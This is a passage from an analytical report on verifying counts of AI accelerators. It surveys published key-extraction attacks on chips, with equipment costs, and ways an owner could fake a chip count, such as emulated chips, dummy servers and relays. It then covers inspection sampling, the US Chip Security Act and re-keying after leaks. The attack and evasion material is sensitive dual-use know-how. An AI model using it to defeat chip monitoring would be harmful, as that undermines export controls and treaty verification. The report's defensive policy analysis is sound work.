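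The third route uses power and radiation side channels. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, so an attacker can record them while the chip uses its key and then work out the key statistically. EUCLEAK did this with about €10,000 of equipment. Recordings are harder to collect from an H100, because its Identity Key signs a certificate only at a full reset. An attacker who needs a thousand recordings may have to reset the GPU a thousand times. Some side-channel attacks also require a practice chip whose key the attacker knows. A buyer cannot choose an H100's key, but might be able to practise on a cheaper product with the same security controller, as Roche did with a programmable smartcard.

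Optical attacks go through the back of the die. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and makers of large processors mount the die face down, which leaves the back accessible once the cooling equipment is removed. The light a transistor reflects changes slightly with its electrical state. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) reported reading the contents of a chip's registers, including keys, from one or a few images of this reflected light. *Chypnosis* (2025) combined laser imaging with a lowered supply voltage, which stops the chip without erasing its data.

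The imaging equipment is expensive, but lasers can also cause faults, and the equipment for this has become cheap. *SoK: A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) traces the technique back to a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, which caused only random faults. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes a more precise system that Kévin Courdesses built to attack the RP2350, a low-cost microcontroller, and puts the price of such home-built systems below €1,000.

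The last route is to take the chip apart and read the stored bits with an electron or ion beam. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) describes doing this to the RP2350. Under a focused ion beam, contacts connected to programmed and unprogrammed bits differ in brightness. The machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run, although an attacker can rent time on one. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) mentions university machines for rent from $50, but notes that using them takes a lot of training. IOActive estimates one to two weeks to develop the method and then one to two days per chip.

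| Route | Published example | Equipment | Work on each further chip | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | AMD Zen 1, 2019 | Little beyond a computer | Little, once someone knows the flaw | Yes |
| Voltage fault | AMD Zen 3, 2021 | About $42 | 46.5 minutes on average | Yes |
| Radiation side channel | EUCLEAK, 2024 | About €10,000 | A few minutes with the device, then about 24 hours of calculation | Yes |
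| Optical imaging | *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, 2020 | Probably over €200,000 for a high-end microscope | One or a few images, after preparation | Usually |
| Ion-beam imaging | RP2350, 2025 | Several hundred thousand dollars, or rental | One to two days | No |

A single countermeasure may achieve little, as the RP2350 shows. Raspberry Pi designed the chip with fault detectors and offered a prize for extracting a secret from it. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes successful attacks with voltage, electromagnetic pulses, lasers and an ion beam. Even so, one winner, quoted in Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, called the challenge a multi-month project with many dead ends.

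### What changes at 5 nanometres and below

The RP2350 is made on a 40-nanometre process, while leading AI accelerators are made on processes named 5 nanometres or less. (The names mark generations and no longer match any measurement on the chip.) Smaller features mainly obstruct attacks that must hit or alter a particular transistor. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that features below 7 nanometres are finer than most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. A laser spot also covers more transistors at once on a leading-edge chip. The fault-injection survey acknowledges that feature size imposes limits, but cites numerous studies that still changed single bits or bytes in modern chips.

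Other ways of extracting a key depend much less on feature size. A voltage fault disturbs a whole region of the chip, and a firmware flaw is the same at any scale. The fuses may not shrink as much as the transistors, because they must carry the current that programs them.

Stacked memory helps the defender because it leaves no removable module for an attacker to put an interposer under. But makers increasingly assemble processors from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon connected within one package, and attackers can try to intercept signals on those connections. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) lists probing of the connections, new side channels and the swapping of individual chiplets as threats. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), most proposals for such systems put the root of trust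 in one central chiplet. If a maker built that chiplet on an older, cheaper process, the smaller features of the other chiplets would not protect the key.

Backside power delivery could do more to stop optical attacks. It moves the power wiring to the back of the die, where the metal blocks infrared light in both directions. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel has it in production on its 18A process, Samsung plans it for its 2-nanometre process, and TSMC will introduce it with A16. The H100 is made on an earlier TSMC process that lacks it.

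This protection may weaken with time, because chip makers have to look inside their own products to diagnose faults. They are turning to electron beams. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes the equipment, says these can pass through the metal layers and show finer detail than light. *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), a poster from TSMC and Thermo Fisher, covers electron-beam probing of an A16 device with backside power. For now, having to use electron beams still raises an attacker's costs, because they require a vacuum and extensive sample preparation.

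The cost also depends on how the chip stores its key. An antifuse is harder to read than a burnt fuse, because programming it only creates a tiny conducting path through an insulating layer. IOActive managed to read antifuses and expects its method to apply broadly, but had not tested it on other manufacturing processes or other makers' designs. In its simple form, the method cannot tell apart two neighbouring bits that share a contact. A designer can exploit this by storing the opposite of each key bit next to it, so that every pair looks the same. IOActive thinks an attacker could probably get around this by cutting or grounding some of the chip's wires.

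Keys from a physical unclonable function are even harder to read from a dismantled chip, because the chip stores no copy of them. *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018) describes a cell in which some of the damage to the insulator looks almost the same as undamaged material, although a very resourceful attacker might still detect it. This protection does not help against the other four routes, which target a running chip while its key is in use.

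### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria scheme scores an attacker's effort on a single scale. The version for European certificates, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), is a draft based on an earlier international document. It assigns separate points for "identification", which means developing and demonstrating an attack, and "exploitation", which means repeating it on another device using the first attacker's instructions. These correspond closely to *F* and *c*.

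IOActive's attack shows how the scoring works. The ratings below apply the published scale to IOActive's figures and are not an official evaluation.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 (one to two weeks) | 4 (one to two days) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Number of chips needed | 0 (fewer than ten) | 0 (fewer than ten) |
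| Equipment | 5 (over €200,000) | 6 (over €200,000) |
| Practice chips with known secrets | 0 (on sale to anyone) | Not applicable |
| Total | 13 | 14 |

The sum is 27. If no easier attack existed, the chip would count as resistant to attackers of "moderate" potential. The top grade requires 31 points. Evaluators may lower the equipment rating if an attacker can rent the machine. Lowering it one level reduces the total to 23, which drops the chip a grade. An accelerator could score higher in the last row, because nobody outside the maker can get a practice chip with a known key. A tightly controlled practice chip can add as many as nine points.

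The scale has drawbacks for counting AI chips. It rates the effort of repeating an attack once, whether the attacker has one chip or ten thousand. It also assumes a fairly short test. ENISA suggests about three person-months for a new chip, and a state could spend far longer. One of ENISA's examples treats a one-week attack on a smartcard as impractical if the issuer cancels a lost card within days. That reasoning fails when the attacker owns the chip, because an owner who extracts the key from their own GPU will not report it lost.

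### Which adversaries could afford it

Ansari matches the three classes of adversary to different methods of attack. Commercial firms would mostly exploit weak firmware or faulty licence checks. Well-funded private groups could also use side channels and voltage faults on selected chips. States have failure-analysis laboratories, where they can edit or probe circuits, or reverse-engineer a whole design.

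The published prices suggest that commercial firms could do more than this. A company that owns ten thousand GPUs can easily afford $42 of parts or a €10,000 test bench. Legal risk and a shortage of specialists are more likely than equipment prices to hold it back. The main adversary Petrie considers, a secret non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion, also has far more resources than an ordinary private group. Petrie's aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

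Ansari's argument that even a state could not physically attack thousands of chips also depends on the extraction method. If IOActive's method worked on an accelerator at the same speed, ten machines could process a thousand chips in 100 to 200 days. The machines would cost several million dollars, which a state can afford. But the thousand GPUs would have cost about $31 million, and none of them would work afterwards.

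### When an attack pays

If an attacker extracts keys from *n* chips of the same model, the average cost per chip is *c* + *F*/*n*. The attack pays when

*c* + *F*/*n* < *V*,

where *V* is the value gained per chip. Suppose that *F* is $5 million and *c* is $2,000. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, since nobody has published a measurement for a leading-edge accelerator.

| Chips attacked (*n*) | Share of *F* per chip | Total cost per chip |
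|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100,000 | $102,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $2,500 |

If *V* were $31,000, the price of an H100, the attack would become worthwhile at 173 chips. *V* could be much lower for a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, and much higher for a state that believes its security depends on a secret training run. Any penalty the attacker expects if caught would add to the cost.

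A high *F* therefore deters small owners but not large ones. To deter someone with 10,000 chips, the designer has to raise *c*. For an off-switch, Petrie proposes doing this by scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them on every chip without damaging the surrounding logic. Ansari doubts that the circuits can be as small as Petrie suggests once they include protection against side-channel and fault attacks.

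Attestation is harder to protect in this way. In Petrie's main design, the chip only checks signatures made elsewhere, so it needs no secret. A chip that proves its identity has to sign, and if it signs with one key, the attacker needs to extract only that key. A designer could require signatures from many independent keys in different parts of the die, but this would make the certificate larger and the check more complicated.

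*F* can also fall after the chips are on sale. ENISA pessimistically assumes that the first attacker passes on complete instructions, though it notes that rival criminal groups might not share them. AI tools that find flaws in code could also lower *F* for the firmware route, where most of the work is searching for flaws. The 18 vulnerabilities that NVIDIA's team found do not show how large that saving would be. A tenfold saving would reduce *F* in the example to $500,000. The cost per chip would then fall from $102,000 to $12,000 for an attacker with 50 chips, and from $7,000 to $2,500 for one with 1,000. Small attackers, whom a high *F* had kept out, would therefore save the most per chip.

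### Whether the chip has to survive

If each extraction destroys a $31,000 GPU, *c* in the example rises from $2,000 to $33,000. Some attackers could accept that cost. As Positive Technologies notes, unencrypted keys read from the fuses of a ruined chip still let someone impersonate it. A criminal who wants to pose as a genuine GPU and collect customers' data might need only one key, and could take it from a GPU that had already failed if its fuses were still readable.

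An owner who wants to move a registered GPU to a secret site while a copy answers for it needs the original to keep working. That rules out dismantling the GPU, however cheap ion-beam time becomes. Optical access is possible but risky, because the owner has to expose the back of an expensive die and then restore its cooling. Firmware flaws, voltage faults and side channels are more practical, and smaller transistors and backside power do least to block them.

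## What a stolen key does to a count of chips

An owner who has copied a registered GPU's key can move the GPU to a secret site and leave behind a computer that uses the key to respond in its place. There are other ways to falsify a count of chips, some of which need no key.

### Chips that were never registered

The simplest way to make the count too low is to keep a chip out of the register. Nobody challenges an unregistered chip, so its owner needs no key.

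Smuggling into China shows how large this gap can get. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought in computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips through university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia. These smugglers did not need to defeat attestation, because no law required proof of where exported chips were.

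A regulator can look for unregistered chips by comparing the register with factory output, or by searching for undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow chips through the supply chain. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to detect, and that advances in distributed training will let many small sites work as one. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large cluster, but Ansari notes that a regulator cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation by power use alone. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method.

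If makers register every chip at the factory, an owner can no longer leave one out of the count. The owner instead has to make a registered chip appear to be somewhere it isn't, and a stolen key is very useful for that.

### An emulated chip at the declared site

Suppose an owner moves a registered accelerator 3,000 kilometres to a secret site. If the owner doesn't have the accelerator's key, they have to relay each challenge to the accelerator. This delays every answer by at least 20 milliseconds, and a regulator who times the answers should notice.

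An owner with a copy of the key can replace the accelerator at the declared site with an ordinary computer. The computer signs each challenge there, so the answer arrives on time. Timing only measures the distance to whatever device signs the answer, so it doesn't reveal that the accelerator is gone. Looking for duplicate identities doesn't reveal it either, as long as the real chip doesn't answer challenges. The register still shows the right number of chips, even though one of them is being used in secret.

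Power records might show that many chips had been moved. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so if 10,000 of them left a data centre, its peak demand would fall by about seven megawatts. The owner could hide this by running heaters or older chips, at some expense. If only a few dozen chips were missing, the drop would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Records of network traffic have the same limitation, and the owner may be the one supplying them, so the reliable check is to inspect the site in person.

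### One identity in two places

An owner might also run an unregistered accelerator under a registered chip's identity, so that both can pass a customer's or an official's check. The register then shows one chip when there are two. If two regulators keep separate registers and each sees a different one of the two chips, their combined count includes both but wrongly lists both as properly registered.

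Duplicate detection works well here if both copies answer from places far apart and somebody compares the results, but the comparison does not reveal who made the copy. A rival could extract a key while a chip was in transit, then use it to attest to a cloud customer in a forbidden country, making the honest owner look like a smuggler. A thief with the maker's signing root could frame any owner this way without touching a chip, by certifying a new key in the name of the victim's chip. Guilty owners could also claim that somebody had framed them.

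If inspectors visit and find the accelerator where the owner declared it to be, the owner has not moved it but might still have supplied the copied key to someone else. A regulator should therefore treat a duplicate as a reason to inspect, not as proof of a violation.

### Chips that do not exist

Whoever has the signing root can also certify chips that don't exist. If a treaty requires reductions, a party can use this to exaggerate its stock and give up fewer real chips. Suppose each party must cut its declared chips by a third, and one party has 100,000. If it declares honestly, it keeps about 66,700. If it invents another 20,000, it declares 120,000 and has to remove 40,000. It can remove the 20,000 invented chips and 20,000 real ones, and keep 80,000 real chips.

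Any computer can answer challenges on behalf of an invented chip, so timing and duplicate checks do not expose these chips. Factory records would expose them if the register accepted only chips listed in those records and the thief could not alter the records. Inspectors who had to certify each chip's destruction would also notice that an invented chip was missing, unless the owner gave them convincing scrap.

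| Method of cheating | Stolen secret | Effect on the count | Duplicate detection | Timing | Power and network checks | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered chip at a secret site | None | Too low | No | No | Possibly, if the site is large | Only if inspectors find the site |
| Moved chip answers through a relay | None | Right number, wrong place | No | Yes, if the chip is far away | Possibly, if many chips move | Yes |
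| Emulated chip answers for a moved one | Device key | Right number, wrong place | Not if the real chip stays silent | No | Possibly, if many chips move | Yes |
| Unregistered chip uses a registered identity | Device key | Too low | Yes, if both answer | Helps to show that there are two | Unlikely | Yes, if inspectors visit the extra chip |
| Invented chip | Signing root | Too high | No | No | Possibly, if there are many | Yes |
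| Rival framed with a copied or false identity | Device key or signing root | Right number, but the owner looks guilty | Raises a misleading alarm | May locate the copy | No | Shows that the real chip has not moved |

### Relay attacks on attested connections

Several papers from 2026 examine relays in Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report, which the protocol is meant to tie to that connection so that the client can confirm that the machine it checked is the one reading its data.

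*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains how a relay breaks this link. The attacker opens a connection to a genuine machine and gets a report containing information specific to that connection. The attacker then reuses that information in a separate connection with the client, and can read both connections even though no key leaves the genuine machine. A diversion attack is similar but simpler, because it steers the client's connection to a machine the attacker has already compromised.

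Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of seven ways to tie a report to a connection, and none prevented relays, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected products include the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. *TEE Anchor* gives a more favorable assessment of designs that put the server's certificate in the report, and predicts that attesting after the connection is set up would also prevent relays.

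*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) distinguishes two ways for an attacker to receive a client's secrets while the genuine service keeps running. In the first, the attacker uses a live protected machine that the client's rules accept. In the second, the attacker copies what a machine needs to receive the secrets and uses the copy elsewhere. For a chip count, the first is equivalent to a relay and the second to a stolen key.

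Like the GPU report borrowed in the TEE.fail experiments, these relays can attach a valid identity to the wrong machine, but they do not change the number of chips. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a case where a malicious program requests its evidence from another, legitimate machine. The two machines could be in the same rack, where the delay would be far too short to stand out.

*TEE Anchor* proposes that the machine also prove which organisation it belongs to, so that a client can insist on an organisation where physical attacks are infeasible. This helps a hospital choosing a cloud company but, like Intel's ownership endorsements, does little for a regulator who suspects the organisation itself.

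### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. Let *p* be the share of declared chips that are missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random picks all find a chip in place with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a 95 per cent chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

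| Share missing | Missing chips in a register of one million | Inspections for a 95% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the register if the share of missing chips stays the same. If 1 per cent are missing, 299 inspections are enough whether the register lists 100,000 chips or ten million. But a cheat probably needs a certain number of chips rather than a certain share. Ten thousand hidden chips are 1 per cent of a register of one million but 0.1 per cent of a register of ten million, so the larger register needs ten times as many inspections.

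Inspectors can also spread their checks over several months. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 50 inspections a month give about a 40 per cent chance of discovering a missing chip in the first month and about a 95 per cent chance by the end of the sixth, as long as the owner does not return the missing chips in the meantime.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently. In practice they would like to visit a few sites and check many chips at each, which can make the formula greatly overstate their chance of finding a missing chip. Suppose there are 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each, and 1 per cent of all the chips are missing. Inspectors visit ten sites and check 30 chips at each, or 300 in total. They have a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap if every site has lost 1 per cent of its chips, but only a 10 per cent chance if one site has lost all its chips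 and the others none, because they have to pick that site. Counting the occupied racks at a site does not help if they contain dummies, so the inspectors need to visit more sites.

Audits also need to come with little warning. Rehman criticises the March committee text of the American Chip Security Act for providing only for "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The owner could also use the warning to bring missing chips back.

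Looking for very small gaps also turns up clerical errors. If these affect 0.1 per cent of an honest country's entries, 2,995 inspections will find about three discrepancies. The agreement would need a procedure for resolving them before anyone treated them as cheating.

### Recognising a chip without its key

The table of inspections also assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip is missing. If they notice only with probability *q*, the formula becomes

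1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

With 1 per cent missing and *q* at one half, inspectors need 598 inspections instead of 299. Suppose they check each chip by sending a challenge and accepting a valid signature. An owner with a copied key can put a dummy board in the server and have a hidden computer sign for it. For those chips *q* is zero, so no number of inspections will find the fraud.

Dummies are a realistic concern. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British think tank, describes smugglers who showed inspectors non-functional replica servers while diverting the real ones. The smugglers did not need keys because the inspectors did not ask for signatures. Printed serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas, since anyone who can build a replica can copy a label.

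Inspectors therefore need to establish that the object in front of them is a working accelerator, and then which one it is. To check that it works, they could disconnect the server from outside networks and give it a calculation that only a chip of the declared type could finish in time. This would not identify the individual chip. An owner with 5,000 accelerators and 10,000 entries in the register could move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, using copied keys to present the identities declared at each site.

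The shared-counter fingerprint developed by Tee and Happel could prevent this. It suits inspections better than remote checks because it is too slow for precise timing over a network, which doesn't matter to an inspector standing next to the machine. At the error rate in their small trial, 299 inspections of honestly reported chips would give three or four mismatches, which a second run could probably resolve. The regulator would have to record each fingerprint before the owner could cheat, and would need evidence that it stays stable as the chip ages. Inspectors could instead fix a seal with a unique pattern to each board on their first visit and photograph the seal.

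IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that private firms check exported chips, with random visits as the basic standard. An auditor would compare the number of servers with the expected number, then examine a small random sample more closely. This closer check should not depend on the chip's key.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The current American debate is mostly about smugglers, not treaties between rival states. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who studied location checks with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The three researchers assessed five groups of methods: in-person inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and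 repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria.

CSET simulated the costs in more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. It concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine a ping system with a small number of physical inspections.

This result is sensible for smugglers who buy chips through a reseller and ship them on. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, and most of the people involved presumably could not extract a key. The result should not be applied to a state that can extract keys. If every missing chip has an emulated replacement at its declared site, pings find none of them. A regulator might still use pings against ordinary smugglers, but would have to calculate the number of inspections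 as if there were no pings.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary, describes more of the CSET design. The system would need between 39 and 500 "landmark" servers to time the chips' answers. Signing the answers in software would be cheap but not very secure. Signing in hardware would be the most secure but would exclude chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise.

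R Street Institute objects that this would add a network path to the chip's protected environment. It also objects that attackers could overload the landmark servers or manipulate network delays, and that smugglers could put chips where the location estimate is ambiguous. The first objection seems overstated, because GPUs already send signed attestation reports to distant verifiers. But new firmware could contain new flaws, and the 2019 attack on AMD's processors showed that a firmware flaw can be enough to copy a key. The objection about ambiguous locations is harder to dismiss, especially near a border.

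The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips sold abroad. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, and that the text of the package could appear within days. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not passed the package as of 5 December.

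The committee text that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It also limits the duty to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, so the department could not require key storage that nobody yet sells.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip industry trade body that counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the magazine's interview, the representatives never put this in writing and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that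 would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, its GPU monitoring software. The software lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites.

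The software may be least convincing for older chips. *Маячок в видеокарте?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on the announcement, reports that the software supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers cryptographic attestation only on the last two. For an H100, which is a Hopper chip, the regulator would then rely on unsigned data from a program running on the suspect's server. Nvidia has not disclosed how the software determines location, but says that it only reads data and cannot switch a GPU off.

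Fear of a remote off-switch has been prominent in the debate over the bill. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an AI safety group's defence of the bill, responds that the text may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. Supporters have said less about stolen keys. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), written by an advocacy group and a company that sells location checks, assumes that the chip contains a key nobody can extract. A regulator would most need to test that assumption, and GeoComply has a commercial reason to be optimistic about it.

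### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

If the attacker is a state, Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, as a nuclear inspector's seal does, even if the hardware can't prevent it. Tee and Happel propose doing without stored keys, which comes close to arguing that a key is worthless if a state can extract it, though hardly anyone argues this outright.

The sampling arithmetic supports Ansari's argument up to a point. If a state opens 10,000 chips in a register of one million and breaks a seal each time, 299 random inspections have a 95 per cent chance of finding a broken seal. This works even if the state puts every chip back, so inspections can reveal that a key may have been copied before the owner has used it. A state would have to accept that risk or cheat on a much smaller scale.

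But a seal shows only whether somebody opened the case. It will still be intact if someone copied a key through a firmware flaw, or if they attacked the chip before the inspectors sealed it. The seal must also be hard to forge. Somebody has to check it in person, so tamper evidence is of no use in a country that refuses inspections.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, one of the more ambitious mechanisms for monitoring chips, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Seals on existing server cases could come much sooner, but they make routine repairs awkward because somebody has to witness the repairs or replace the seals afterwards.

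Extractable keys are still useful. With them, a regulator can check every chip every day and catch owners who cannot or will not pay for an extraction. A state must also prepare a copy for each chip before moving it, which takes time and involves people who might reveal the plan. But the keys do not reduce the number of inspections needed against a state that has already made the copies. If the smallest violation that matters is 1 per cent of the register, inspectors still have to examine 299 chips, however many valid signatures the regulator receives.

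## Re-keying, repairing or replacing accelerators already in use

When a secret leaks, a regulator has to stop trusting some chips without losing track of the legitimate ones. The difficulty depends mainly on whether each chip still holds a secret the thief does not have.

### The bootstrapping problem

Suppose a thief has copied the only secret in a registered accelerator, its private key *d*, and the regulator wants to replace that key. The accelerator generates a new key pair, signs the new public key with *d*, and sends it to the regulator. The thief can do the same on a laptop. Both signatures are valid, so the regulator cannot tell which new key came from the accelerator.

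A more elaborate exchange does not help, because the accelerator computes every answer from the regulator's question, public information and *d*, and the thief has all of these. A statement that the accelerator generated the new key internally does not help either, because the accelerator would have to sign it with *d*, so the thief could forge it.

If the thief is an outsider, the regulator will probably receive two conflicting requests and can send someone to investigate. But an owner who copied the key would send only one request, from the laptop, and nobody would complain.

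The regulator therefore needs something the thief lacks. A second secret in the chip would work if someone recorded the matching public key before the theft. Otherwise, the regulator must rely on a physical property of the silicon or send an inspector to the machine.

| What leaked | What the thief still lacks | Best recovery | Chips to visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | Every other chip's key | Revoke the key, inspect the chip and re-enrol it | One |
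| Keys exposed by a firmware flaw | The secret from which the chip derives its keys | Update, derive new keys and reject the old version | Only those that miss the deadline |
| Shared key, or any key through a boot ROM flaw | Possibly nothing | Replace the chip, or add an external security module | Every chip of the model |
| Signing root | Every device key | Certify the same public keys under a new root | None |
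| Database of device secrets | Any secret that the maker did not keep | Treat every listed chip as exposed, then inspect and re-enrol it | Every chip in the database |

### Recovery from each kind of leak

If someone steals the device key of one Intel server, an inspector can watch the owner carry out a factory reset and can then register the new key. Nvidia documents no way to give an H100 a new identity key, so the inspector would have to register something else, such as a numbered seal or a fingerprint of the chip.

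Tee and Happel propose recording each chip's fingerprints before it is sold, for use in location checks. The same records could help an inspector confirm that a GPU with a revoked key is the one that left the factory. The maker would need to record enough fingerprints for years of checks. Nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable through transport, restarts and changes in temperature. Tee and Happel also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that an owner who has learned to fake results for the known ones cannot be sure of passing the next check.

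A firmware flaw is easier to recover from if the chip ties its keys to its firmware, as Intel's chips do in a TCB recovery. Nvidia's GPUs apparently do this for their attestation key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's confidential-computing design, reports that the GPU derives the key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, so a firmware update replaces it. The update does not help if the flaw also exposed the fused secret.

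No update can repair a boot ROM or make a leaked shared key secret again. Replacing 100,000 accelerators at $31,000 each would cost $3.1 billion, not counting the resale value of the old ones. The cheaper option is to leave the accelerator in place and attach a module with its own key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses several server parts that could serve as this module. One is the plug-in control module that some servers use for management and security, which an operator can replace without changing the motherboard. Another is the network card, which carries the accelerator's traffic to other servers.

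The network card is more informative because it can observe that traffic directly. An attacker could more easily give the control module false readings. Either part can prove only its own identity, so an owner could unplug it from the accelerator and connect it to a dummy. To prevent this, the inspector would have to seal the module and the accelerator together, and the regulator would then rely on the seal.

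Petrie and Aarne do not give a price for such a module. They roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with strong support from the top. A 5 per cent increase on the accelerator alone would be about $1,550 per H100, or $155 million for 100,000.

Recovery from the theft of a signing root can be quick, because the thief does not have the chips' private keys. The maker creates a new root and uses it to certify the public keys on its factory list. Verifiers then stop trusting the old root, and the chips the thief invented drop off the register because they were never on the list.

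Re-keying takes little computation. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a proposed attestation scheme for industrial controllers, measured it at about 35 microseconds per device, so a million devices would take about 35 seconds. Distributing the new certificates takes longer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that a verifier gets an Nvidia GPU's own certificate from the GPU and the certificates above it from the driver. A driver update could replace the certificates from the driver, and Nvidia could publish the new device certificates separately for verifiers to match with each GPU's public key.

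All this depends on the factory list being genuine. If the thief could add entries to it, the maker would certify the invented chips again. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring production publish its own table of public keys, so that outsiders can compare them. The maker also has to keep its certificate root separate from the key that authorises firmware, or the thief could copy the device keys too. AMD failed to separate them on its first Epyc processors.

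If someone steals a database of device secrets, the factory list of public keys no longer helps, because the thief can impersonate any chip on it. The regulator has to assume that the thief copied every entry. Re-keying the chips remotely then requires a secret that the maker never kept, such as the root sealing key of each SGX processor, which Intel says it erases. The chip must also have derived a public key from that secret and registered it before the theft. Registering this backup key at the factory would cost almost nothing. Without it, someone has to visit every chip in the database.

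### Re-enrolling 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators to re-enrol in person, and its inspectors can process 500 a day. The work would take 200 working days, or 40 weeks. If a team of two can process 25 accelerators a day, the country would need 20 teams to maintain that rate. With 72 accelerators to a rack, they would get through about seven racks a day in total.

The fleet loses little computing time if accelerators can keep running until an inspector arrives. If each one is then out of use for a full day during those 280 calendar days, the loss is about 0.4 per cent. If the regulator orders every exposed accelerator to stop until it is inspected, the average wait would be about 140 days, and the fleet would lose half its computing time over the period.

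A regulator would do better to revoke the certificates immediately but keep the accelerators on its register as "declared but unverified" and let their owners use them. Hospitals and other customers would then stop sending data to machines that may be impostors. Owners can fix a firmware flaw without waiting for an inspector, so a deadline of a few weeks is reasonable.

During the 40 weeks, the count relies partly on inspection and partly on the owner's claims. After 60 working days, inspectors have checked 30,000 accelerators and 70,000 are still unverified. If the inspectors chose the 30,000 at random and found 1 per cent missing, the regulator can expect about 700 of the rest to be missing too. If they worked through the sites in an order known to the owner, the first 30,000 are little guide to the others, because the owner could keep any gaps at the sites due to be inspected last and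 fill them before the inspectors arrive.

Checking accelerators in random order is slower than going site by site, since inspectors must keep travelling between sites. As a compromise, they can start with a random sample of about 300 accelerators and then go through the sites one at a time. Inspectors need to seal each accelerator or record its fingerprint on the first visit, so that its owner cannot enrol it twice.

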